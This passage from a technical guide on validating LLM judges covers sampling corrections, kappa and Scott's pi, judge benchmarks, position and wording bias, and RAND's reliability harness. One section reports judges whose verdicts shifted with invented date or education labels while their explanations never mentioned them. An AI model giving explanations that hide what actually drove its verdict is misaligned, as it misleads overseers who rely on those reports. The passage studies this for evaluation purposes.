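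*Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* suggests running an evaluator over unlabelled outputs and sending the likely failures to people first. This works well for collecting examples, but if the evaluator is the judge under test, people see fewer of the bad outputs it misses. Suppose the shop's agent labels all 31 replies that the judge failed and a random 31 of the 169 that it passed. The first group contains 24 bad replies and the second, on average, 6.6. The judge then appears to have caught 24 of 30.6 bad replies, a TNR of 78%, when the true figure is 40%. The engineers can correct this by counting each labelled reply from the second group as 169/31, or about 5.5, replies, which raises the estimated number of bad replies the judge passed from 6.6 to 36.

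*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to choose which outputs to label. It suits judges that score on a scale, when the team wants to know how closely those scores follow human graders' scores. Several other models first score every output, which costs little, and the team computes how well the judge agrees with them over the whole collection. The team then draws 20 random subsets of the size its labeling budget allows and picks the one where the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to their agreement over the whole collection. People label only that subset.

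Across 15 datasets, the method's average error in estimating the judge's reliability was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels. The saving is largest where labels are expensive, and Unell and colleagues estimated it at up to $1,041.67 on one medical dataset. The method assumes that a subset typical of agreement between models is also typical of agreement between the judge and people. If all the models miss the same bad outputs, their scores can't help the team pick a subset that contains enough of those outputs. For a pass-or-fail judge, a correctly weighted random sample with extra labels for likely failures is easier to defend.

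### Cohen's kappa

The simplest summary of the table is the share of outputs on which the judge and the human label agree. In the support example that is 133 + 24 = 157 of 200, or 78.5%. A judge that passed every reply without reading it would still agree on 140 of the 200, or 70%, so the figure needs a baseline. Cohen's kappa supplies one:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the judge and the humans kept their overall pass rates but gave their verdicts independently of each other. The judge passes 84.5% of the replies and the humans pass 70%, so by chance both would pass $0.845 \times 0.70 = 59.15\%$ of them and both would fail $0.155 \times 0.30 = 4.65\%$. Chance agreement is therefore 63.8%, and

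$$\kappa = \frac{0.785 - 0.638}{1 - 0.638} = 0.41$$

The judge's kappa is about 0.4, which means its agreement with the human labels is about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect. A judge that passes everything has a kappa of zero. With 200 replies, the plausible range for this judge's kappa is about 0.25 to 0.56, so a second judge with a kappa of 0.48 on a sample of this size may be no better.

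Raw agreement also depends heavily on the share of good outputs in the sample. With the same TPR of 95% and TNR of 40%, the shop's judge would agree with the humans on 67.5% of replies if half of them were good and on 92% if 95% of them were. Its kappa would change less, but would still fall from 0.35 to 0.30. Kappa is therefore most useful for comparing judges on the same labelled outputs, and comparing kappas from different products is risky.

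Some researchers prefer Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched to it in *Judging the Judges* after using kappa in an earlier version of the study. They objected that kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate, which reduces the penalty for a judge that passes more than people do. That leniency is one of the things a team wants to detect. Scott's pi instead uses the average of the two pass rates for both raters. For the shop's judge, pi is 0.39 and kappa is 0.41. For a judge that passes everything, pi is −0.18 and kappa is zero.

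### High agreement and a wrong score

Even a high agreement figure leaves room for a badly wrong pass rate. Call the number of bad outputs that the judge passes $b$, the number of good outputs that it fails $g$, and the total $N$. Then

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{b + g}{N}, \qquad \text{error in the pass rate} = \frac{b - g}{N}$$

In the support example, the judge and the humans disagree on 43 of 200 replies, or 21.5%, and the reported pass rate is 14.5 points too high. The error in the pass rate can't exceed the disagreement rate, and the two are equal if all the judge's mistakes are in the same direction. So with 90% agreement, the reported pass rate can still be off by up to 10 points.

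Thakur and colleagues found such errors. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judges, given the accepted answers, marked each response correct or incorrect. The task was deliberately easy to grade. Three people marked 1,200 answers, and on average each agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time, so human disagreement could explain very little of the judges' error. Nearly all the judges had high raw agreement with people, but some gave scores 10 to 20 points away from the human ones. One small judge, Llama 3 8B, agreed with people well over 80% of the time but had a Scott's pi of only 0.59. The best judges had a Scott's pi of about 0.88, compared with 0.96 for people, and their scores differed from the human ones by up to 5 points.

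Thakur and colleagues also write that judges with more than 90% agreement could be more than 10 points off. That is impossible under the formulas above if both figures come from the same answers, so one of them may be an average over several models. An error of more than 10 points is possible when agreement is between 80 and 90%.

Overall agreement can also hide a kind of mistake that the judge rarely catches. GPT-4 Turbo marked as incorrect 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of answers that were too vague, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI". A team that has sorted its failures into kinds, as error analysis requires, can measure agreement separately for each kind. At the shop, the judge might catch nearly every wrong refund amount but miss almost every reply that leaves out the 14-day limit.

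Weak agreement mattered much less for ranking. A program that marked an answer correct if it contained an accepted answer word for word had a Scott's pi of 0.64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as humans did (a rank correlation of 0.99). It was too strict, but about equally so with every model. The judges are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher on such an easy task, but the arithmetic applies to any judge.

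### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest recent comparison covers models released up to March 2026. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three sets of paired answers:

- MT-bench, with 2,391 comparisons in which people voted for the answer they preferred or called a tie.
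- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs in subjects such as maths and coding, where the label records which answer is objectively better.
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer.

The reported measures for each judge are exact match (the share of verdicts identical to the label) and Cohen's kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the strongest judges on all three benchmarks, and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, was among the weakest.

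| | MT-bench exact match | MT-bench kappa | JudgeBench exact match | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench exact match | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.956 | 0.898 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.803 | 0.392 | 0.656 | 0.271 | 0.852 | 0.679 |

The two judges' exact match rates on MT-bench are less than 5 points apart, but on JudgeBench one is nearly always right and the other does little better than guessing. Across all 21 judges, kappa spans 13.5 points on MT-bench (0.376 to 0.511), 28 on RewardBench and 60.4 on JudgeBench (0.271 to 0.875). MT-bench scores therefore give a team very little basis for choosing a judge.

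The ranking of the judges also changes between benchmarks. Norman and colleagues give the largest move as 14 places in their abstract and 15 in their results. Their published kappas support 15, with Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Some of the movement in the ranking is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-bench are on average less than a point of kappa apart, while the sampling error of one kappa there is, by a rough calculation, about a point and a half. But sampling error doesn't explain Llama's low place on JudgeBench, where its kappa of 0.283 is far below the 0.6 or so of a typical judge in the study. The likelier reason is that predicting people's preferences, as on MT-bench, is a different task from predicting objective correctness, as on JudgeBench. Checking whether a support reply states the returns policy correctly is closer to what JudgeBench tests,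 but neither benchmark can replace labels on the shop's own replies.

These figures probably understate what the newer models can do. For most of the judges with built-in reasoning, Norman and colleagues switched it off or cut it to a minimum, so that all the judges worked under similar conditions and none ran out of space before giving a verdict. They say the results don't describe the same models with reasoning on. They also measured how consistently each judge repeated its verdicts and how much the order and length of answers affected them. A good agreement score didn't guarantee good results on these measures.

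### Why kappa is so low on MT-bench

Norman and colleagues' headline finding is that exact match on MT-bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels: A, B and tie. The numbers don't fit that explanation. With chance agreement of one third, an exact match of 0.849 gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.849 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.77$$

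and the reported kappa is 0.511. To get from 0.849 to 0.511 by chance correction alone, chance agreement would have to be 0.69. Even with only two labels, equally common, it would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.70.

A better explanation is that the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. Norman and colleagues leave every comparison that people called a tie out of exact match. They mention no such exclusion for kappa, and they describe the MT-bench labels as A, B and tie, so kappa almost certainly includes the ties. Including ties lowers agreement a great deal. Zheng and colleagues found only 66% agreement between GPT-4 and people on the same benchmark when they included ties. With a chance level of one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, about what Norman and colleagues report for their strongest judges.

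For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a kappa of 0.511 and a chance level of one third imply a raw agreement of 67.4% with ties included. Including ties, which judges and people agree about poorly, therefore accounts for about 17.5 points of the 33.8-point gap, and correcting for chance accounts for about 16.3. The split would shift by a few points if the three labels were not equally common, and Norman and colleagues don't publish the three-way agreement needed to calculate it exactly.

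Ties cause trouble partly because some judges rarely declare them. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 with people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers, and GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. When people think two answers are equally good or equally bad, such a judge will almost certainly disagree with them. Even when both GPT-4.1 and people chose a winner, they agreed on only 68% of pairs (2,298 agreements and 1,102 disagreements).

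Chance agreement is lowest when labels are evenly distributed, and it is lower with three labels than with two. Norman and colleagues are wrong to add that evenly distributed labels raise it. On RewardBench, where the right answer was equally likely to be in either position, a chance level of one half does explain most of the gap (14.8 of the 17.3 points for Mixtral 8x22B).

Their advice to report kappa next to raw agreement is still sound. But the 34 to 41 points don't measure how far chance inflates agreement, and they are not a valid discount for a pass-or-fail judge, which has no ties. The shop's gap is just as large, from 78.5% raw agreement to a kappa of 0.41, but all of it comes from chance, because the judge and the humans both pass most replies and would often agree even if their verdicts were unrelated.

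### Verdicts on single criteria

In all three of those benchmarks, the judge chooses the better of two answers. A judge with a rubric instead decides whether one output satisfies one criterion, and *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests that task directly. The benchmark contains 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a model's response and a criterion. The responses are real model outputs, because deliberately constructed failures may not resemble those that occur in actual use.

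The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the TNR. Guessing scores 50% no matter how common failures are, and the shop's judge would score 67.5%. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the 2,034 easier cases but only 56.0% on the 1,452 hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the hard cases, so both models were close to guessing there. The best results on the hard cases were 84.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 83.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

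Pan and colleagues built the benchmark from criteria on which models had disagreed. Four models first graded every criterion, and the researchers discarded those on which all four agreed. The four then graded the rest again, one criterion at a time, and the criteria on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' arguments about the remaining criteria, and those on which these two agreed became the hard set. Because even the easy criteria had once divided the models, a judge's error rate on an ordinary rubric should be lower than either set suggests. The score for o3 is also hard to interpret because o3 helped to set the labels.

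Models produced most of the labels. When two people checked a sample of 160, their verdicts matched the labels 85.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. A judge that agreed perfectly with those two people would score only about 85% against the labels, so small differences near the top of the table are meaningless. The large differences lower down are easier to believe. A team that has checked its judge only on clear cases has learned little about borderline ones, so it should find out how many of its labelled outputs are borderline before it trusts a high agreement figure.

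Pan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when they graded one criterion at a time instead of the whole list, and that asking for reasons before the verdict helped. The first finding supports a separate call for each criterion more directly than the evidence that benchmark-wide conclusions stay the same either way.

### When experts disagree

So far we have treated the human label as correct. That is reasonable for trivia questions, where people agree 98.5% of the time, but many criteria allow more than one defensible verdict. Suppose a reply tells a customer that she can return her shoes and links to the returns page without explaining the steps. Under the criterion "explains how to start a return", one agent passes the reply and another fails it, and each would consider the other's verdict reasonable.

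Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such a task indeterminate. They separate three reasons why human labels vary. People may understand the output or the criterion differently, they may slip, or they may consider both verdicts reasonable and have to pick one because the form allows only one. In their notation,

$$O_i = F_i\,(E_i\,\theta_i^*)$$

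For output $i$, $\theta_i^*$ gives the shares of raters who, on careful reading, would accept only a pass, only a fail, or either. $E_i$ describes how often slips change those answers, and $F_i$ describes which verdict raters pick when they would accept either. $O_i$ gives the shares of passes and fails recorded in the dataset. Different situations can produce the same $O_i$. If 80% of raters fail an output, it could be that 80% think it is bad and 20% think it is good, or that all of them would accept either verdict and 80% happened to tick "fail".

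This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Suppose that either verdict is acceptable for 40 of 200 replies and that the agents, when made to choose, fail all 40. One judge gets 140 of the 160 clear replies right and also fails the 40, so it agrees with the labels on 180 replies, or 90%. Another gets 156 of the clear replies right but passes the 40, so it agrees on only 78%. If either verdict counts as right on the 40, the first judge still scores 90% but the second scores 98%.

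Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect with five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments. When they chose a judge using the usual agreement measures, it performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several correct ratings. People disagree more about toxicity than about refund amounts, so the effect at the shop would probably be smaller. The remedy takes little work in any case. Raters can tick every verdict they consider reasonable, or the team can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are defensible. The team can then report the judge's errors on clear outputs separately from the share of outputs that could go either way.

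Disagreement also affects how high a judge's score can go. People often treat the agreement between two humans as the ceiling, but GPT-4 exceeded it in the MT-bench study (85% against 81%). This is possible because two voters can each depart from the majority view, while a judge that always gives the majority view can differ from a voter only when the voter departs from it. If each voter independently picks the majority answer with probability $q$, two voters agree with probability

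$$q^2 + (1 - q)^2$$

and the majority-following judge agrees with a voter with probability $q$, which is at least as high. If $q$ is the same for every comparison, 81% agreement between voters means that $q$ is about 0.89. If instead voters are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the same judge would reach only 81%. The ceiling in that study therefore lies somewhere between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4's 85% may be close to it or clearly below.

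A team can get closer to the majority view by having several people label each output, but this multiplies the cost. Thakur and colleagues used three people for their first 1,200 answers and one for the rest, after finding that the three rarely disagreed. Husain and Shankar recommend taking labels from one trusted expert. This gives the judge a single standard to meet but doesn't show whether another expert would agree, so it is worth having a second agent label at least part of the sample.

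## Checking whether the judge repeats itself

The table for the support example has one verdict per reply. If the engineers ran the judge again, some verdicts would probably change, and the TPR, TNR and kappa would change with them. Three tests that need no human labels measure how much the verdicts depend on something other than the reply: grading the same outputs again, swapping the order of paired answers, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning.

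The tests pick up both random variation and systematic bias. Averaging several runs reduces random variation, which raises some verdicts and lowers others, but it doesn't reduce systematic bias, which pushes verdicts the same way every time. If a judge favours the first of two answers, the average of a hundred runs will be just as biased as a single run.

### Grading the same outputs again

The engineers keep the 200 replies, the prompt, the model version and the settings fixed, run the judge at least three times, and count the replies on which the runs differ. They have to switch off caching, because reusing a stored response to an earlier request makes any judge look perfectly repeatable.

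A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. In earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite, judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Verdicts still vary somewhat at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues ran 17 of their judges three to five times at that setting and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two runs. Alpha averaged 0.944 on MT-bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench.

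Suppose two runs of the shop's judge differ on 10% of verdicts, or 20 of the 200. The pass rate moves only if more verdicts change in one direction than in the other. Nothing distinguishes the first run from the second, so each change is as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail, and the surplus behaves like heads minus tails in 20 coin tosses. The standard deviation of the change in the pass rate is

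$$\frac{\sqrt{200 \times 0.10}}{200} = \frac{4.5}{200} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

Suppose the engineers rewrite the assistant's instructions and the reported pass rate rises from 84.5% to 88.5%, a gain of 8 replies. Twenty coin tosses produce at least 8 more heads than tails about 6% of the time, and a difference of 8 or more in either direction about 12% of the time. The judge's inconsistency alone could therefore account for the gain. The new replies also differ from the old ones by chance, which makes a 4-point gain even weaker evidence of improvement.

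### More runs or more replies

Averaging several runs reduces the judge's random variation but doesn't make 200 replies any more representative of the shop's customers. With $n$ replies and $k$ runs, the standard error of the reported pass rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}/k}{n}}$$

The judge's variance is 0.05, half the rate at which two runs differ. The total variance of a single verdict is $0.845 \times 0.155 = 0.131$, which leaves 0.081 for real differences between replies.

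| Replies | Runs | Verdicts to pay for | Error from the judge's variation | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

Even an unlimited number of runs on the same 200 replies would leave a standard error of 2.0 points, so grading 400 replies once is better. Repeated runs make more sense when outputs are scarce or when the engineers want to find borderline replies where the judge's verdict changes between runs.

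The assistant may also answer the same question differently each time. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three answers from each model to every question and graded each answer three times. Collecting new answers moved the scores 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as regrading the old ones. The benchmark uses the majority verdict of three judges, which probably makes the grading more consistent, so the ratio may be smaller for a team with one judge.

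Numerical scores can be much less stable than averages suggest. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to changes between runs. The judges' separate figures are lower, 23% for GPT-4.1-mini and 42% for GPT-4o-mini, so the pooled figure probably includes lasting differences between the two judges. Even at the lowest of these figures, a single score of 8 for one answer and 9 for another is poor evidence that the second is better. Averages over many questions are more stable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task and found confidence intervals only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. However, neighbouring models often differ by about that much, so *MÖVE* recommends reading its ranking as broad tiers.

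Besides passing too many replies in general, a judge can favor one system, for example because of version B's chatty style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding questions doesn't reduce this part of the error and only adding judges does. This works as long as the judges don't share the same bias. The paper also points out that a benchmark with one run per item can't separate the judge's random variation from its reactions to particular items.

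### Swapping the order of paired answers

To test for position effects, the engineers send each pair of answers to the judge twice, once in each order. If the judge writes "A" both times, it has chosen a position and not an answer. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred answer changes with the order. Position bias, as Norman and colleagues define it, is

$$|P(\text{A wins}) - 0.5|$$

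over both orders. Each answer appears first exactly once, so a judge that ignores position picks A half the time, however good or bad the answers are.

| Judge | Agreement between runs, MT-bench | Position bias, MT-bench | Flip rate, MT-bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
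| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reported | 0.002 | not reported | not reported |

Of the 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts most consistently and had the largest position bias. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first answer agrees with itself on 100% of reruns, because a rerun keeps the answers in the same order. Swapping the answers reverses every verdict, which gives a position bias of 0.5, the maximum.

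MiniMax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen but had very little position bias, so its flips must have gone in both directions about equally. Some of them would have happened without a swap, since it was also among the least repeatable judges. Judging every pair in both orders cancels a fixed preference for one position, because each answer gets the advantage once. This takes twice as many calls, and when the two verdicts contradict each other, they don't show which answer is better.

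Of the 17 judges with both a published position bias and a flip rate, 9 have a bias larger than its definition allows if every verdict names a winner. In that case, a pair that doesn't flip adds one win to each position, so the bias can't exceed half the flip rate. For Qwen that limit is 0.095. Ties, different samples or a doubled statistic might explain the excess. The contrast between Qwen and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro holds under any of these explanations, but if the figures are doubled, Qwen's real bias is just under the 0.10 that Norman and colleagues treat as severe.

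Answer order affects most judges more on difficult pairs. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-bench to 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped slightly less often on JudgeBench. Older judges were worse. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that when the answers were swapped on JudgeBench, o1-preview kept 85% of its verdicts and JudgeLM-7B only 40%. A team should therefore include hard pairs in the test.

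The shop's judge grades one reply at a time, so it can't favour a reply for appearing first. The engineers can still reverse the order of the criteria, or of any labelled examples in the prompt, and count the verdicts that change.

### Rewording the prompt

The engineers test the wording by writing three or four versions of the judge's prompt that differ only in line breaks, a few synonyms or a typo, and grading the same 200 replies with each. They then compare the share of verdicts that change with the 10% that change in a plain rerun. The direction of the changes matters most. If a new wording changes 24 verdicts, 12 each way, its effect is little more than that of a rerun. But if 20 of the 24 go from fail to pass, the pass rate rises by 8 points, and such an imbalance almost never happens by chance. The engineers then need human labels to decide which wording is closer to the shop's standard.

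Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, ran a similar test on seven judges that rated summaries, chatbot replies and images. They added typos, line breaks or synonyms to each prompt and used a statistical model to estimate an underlying quality $\theta$ for every output. Two measures then describe the judge's consistency:

$$C_V = \frac{\sigma_V}{\mu_V}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

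For each wording, $V$ is the average spread in quality among outputs that got the same rating. $C_V$ is the standard deviation of $V$ across wordings divided by its mean, so a low value means that this spread is similar under every wording. $\rho$ is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates. Choi, Park and colleagues accept a judge if $C_V$ is at most 0.10 and $\rho$ is at least 0.7, and no judge met both conditions on every criterion. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but its $C_V$ for coherence was 0.29.

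They compare a judge with people only in a separate, later step, and their results on images show why. With the prompt fixed, the image judges ordered the images reliably ($\rho$ between 0.80 and 0.96), but their ratings had almost no correlation with human ones.

In pass-or-fail tests, rewording the prompt can change the pass rate without changing $C_V$. If a synonym made the judge rate every output one step higher, more outputs might pass, but $C_V$ would stay the same because the same outputs would still be grouped together. A team should also compare the pass rates under each wording.

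More detailed instructions usually made the judges less sensitive to wording. GPT-4o's $C_V$ for the naturalness of chatbot replies fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 with a detailed prompt and step-by-step reasoning. Choi, Park and colleagues recommend both changes, but in their own results, adding reasoning to the detailed prompt made GPT-4o-mini less stable, and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less stable, on all five criteria.

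### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

A judge may also react to the form of an output. RAND, an American research organisation, publishes free software that edits the outputs and leaves the judge's prompt alone. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe its tests:

- exact duplicates, to see whether the verdict repeats;
- changes to blank lines, spacing or indentation;
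- paraphrases, and longer or shorter versions with the same content;
- rewrites that should reverse the verdict;
- new outputs written to fit each level of a scale;
- edits to an agent's transcript that add or remove a violation.

They tried it with four judges on student essays scored from 1 to 6 (PERSUADE) and on two sets of safety tests (HarmBench and FORTRESS). The figures below show how often a verdict matched the expected one, averaged over the judges.

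| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changes (three kinds) | 35–52.5% | 50–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65% |
| Verdict should reverse | not run | 63.3% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that no judge was reliable across all the benchmarks, and that layout changes reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. A judge that gives the same wrong score every time fails all of these tests, including the one with exact duplicates. On PERSUADE, unchanged essays got the expected score only 37.5% of the time, so rates of 35 to 52.5% after a layout change don't show that the layout mattered. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced reliability more than layout changes did. Each test used about ten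 outputs, so one output moves a judge's result by about 10 points. Anyone running the harness should also compare each judge's verdict on an edited output with its verdict on the original.

In another test on 16 agent transcripts with planted violations, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Gemini also failed 4 of 16 transcripts that should have passed, while the others failed one each. Llama, by far the cheapest judge, did as well as or better than the others on most of the benchmarks. The samples are too small to recommend it, but the results are a reason to test a cheap judge before paying for an expensive one.

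### Influences the judge doesn't mention

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a judge's explanations reveals such influences. Six judges, all from 2025 or earlier, compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts at temperature 0. Each prompt included an invented label for each text, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)". The researchers then switched the labels without changing the texts.

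Claude 3 Haiku chose the first of two creative texts 71 percentage points more often when it was labelled new and the second old than when the labels were swapped. None of its explanations mentioned the dates. GPT-4o's choices between factual answers shifted by 30 points, and its explanations didn't mention the dates either. Labels for the author's education shifted Qwen3-235B's choices between creative texts by 74 points, and 13% of its explanations mentioned them. Gender labels had little effect on any judge.

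It can be sensible to consider the date of a factual answer, since a text from 1950 may be out of date. Considering the date of a short story is harder to justify. The average shift over all the labels was larger for stories than for factual answers (23 points against 18), and the explanations mentioned the labels less often. Mentioning a label didn't prevent a shift. Gemma 3 27B referred to the dates in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts and still moved by 37 points. So a team can't rule out an influence by reading explanations and has to remove or switch the suspected cue. At the shop, the engineers should make sure that the judge's prompt doesn't contain a label such as "new assistant, version B".

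### Length

Early studies found that judges preferred longer answers even when the extra length made them no better. Norman and colleagues measured this bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which is effectively zero, since sampling error alone is about 0.02 with about 2,400 comparisons.

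The result covers one pairwise prompt on MT-bench, and Norman and colleagues warn against extending it to other rubrics. A simple correlation also can't separate length from quality, because a longer answer may be more complete. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026), which shares only its main title with Thakur and colleagues' study, separates the two. It pairs 50 answers with versions padded with filler, and other complete answers with shortened ones. A judge that chose only by length would pick the longer text in both cases. The Claude model in that study slightly favoured the unpadded answers and picked the complete answer over the shortened one 96% of the time.

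The length of a reply may explain little of a judge's disagreement with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two judges with human ratings of 300 replies from GPT-2, an early language model. The correlations were weak, at 0.28 and 0.34, and controlling for length changed them only to 0.27 and 0.36.

A judge can handle length well when choosing the better of two replies but badly when rating how verbose a single reply is. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a judge rated verbosity from 0 to 4 and gave some replies higher scores than they deserved. It attributed these errors to the number of sentences, paragraphs and bullet points. A judge's explanation of its own errors is weak evidence, as the experiment with labels shows, and a prompt in the study tells the judge to count length first and never to give a very long answer a 0 or 1. Still,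 a long reply can contain nothing unnecessary, and a judge that measures verbosity by length will wrongly rate it as verbose. This can happen even if length has a near-zero correlation with the judge's pairwise choices, so a team with a criterion such as "the reply is concise" has to test that criterion separately.

### Verdicts the rubric doesn't explain

A judge can also give an overall verdict that doesn't follow from its verdicts on the criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted equations to predict the overall verdict from the five scores, and counted the rest of the variation as unexplained variance.

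The figure was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 52 to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71 to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Feuer and colleagues report an average of about 55%, which matches their published values only if it includes a ninth result of 0%, which they obtained after converting the verdicts to Elo ratings. The eight results from the verdicts themselves average 61.5%.

Some of that variance isn't error, because the prompt told the judges to weigh each criterion by its importance to the question. Correctness might count for more in a maths question and style in a poem. An equation with the same weights for every question can't fully predict such verdicts. The five scores also carried less separate information than the rubric implies. In one of the two sets of models tested, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, so the scores for "style" and "correctness" ranked the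 models almost identically.

The Elo result matters to anyone reading a leaderboard. Elo, a rating system from chess, turns wins and losses into one number per model. After the conversion, the criteria predicted the ratings perfectly, leaving no unexplained variance. Some of this improvement is legitimate, because each rating pools hundreds of verdicts and random variation averages out. But a judge's consistent preference for something outside the rubric also affects the ratings, and a reader who sees only the ratings can't detect it. Feuer and colleagues therefore mostly analyze the original scores, and a team should keep its own original scores even if it publishes only a ranking.

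### A minimum validation protocol

Norman and colleagues turn their results into five steps for testing a judge before use:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement with people, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0 with caching off, and report the agreement between runs.
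4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one with labels for preference and one with labels for correctness.
5. If agreement between runs is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol suits judges that compare answers. Steps 2 and 5 don't apply to a pass-or-fail judge like the shop's, so the rewording test has to replace them. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt template, so their protocol doesn't include a check on wording. In step 3, the shop should use the same temperature it uses in practice, since a judge that is consistent at 0 may not be at 1. For step 4, the shop's own labelled replies are more useful than a public benchmark.

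A judge can also change after it has passed. Companies that host models sometimes update them without notice. Norman and colleagues collected all their results within five weeks, so they couldn't measure how much such updates matter. The shop can check for changes by regrading the same 200 replies every month. If the pass rate on those replies moves by much more than 2.2 points, the engineers should suspect that the judge has changed before they credit the assistant with any improvement.

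## Measuring how often the judge passes bad outputs

A judge that gives the same verdicts every month also makes the same mistakes every month. To find out how often the shop's judge passes bad replies, the engineers have to look separately at the replies that people failed, because overall agreement mostly reflects whichever kind of output is more common:

$$\text{agreement} = \text{TPR} \times p + \text{TNR} \times (1 - p)$$

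Here $p$ is the true pass rate. If 95% of the assistant's replies were good, the shop's judge would agree with the support agents on 92% of all replies, but a judge that passes every reply would agree on 95%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a judge accepts a system's actual errors. This false-pass rate is 100% minus the TNR, or 60% for the shop's judge. The 36 bad replies it passed make up only 18% of all replies and 21% of passed replies, but both shares would fall if the assistant improved, even if the judge remained equally lenient.

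### How leniency changes the pass rate

The pass-rate equation follows from counting. Of $N$ outputs, $pN$ are good and $(1-p)N$ are bad. The judge passes a share TPR of the good ones and a share $1 - \text{TNR}$ of the bad ones. Adding the two and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\text{reported} = \text{TPR} \times p + (1 - \text{TNR}) \times (1 - p)$$

For the shop, 95% of 70% plus 60% of 30% is 84.5%. Collecting the terms in $p$ makes the effect of leniency easier to see:

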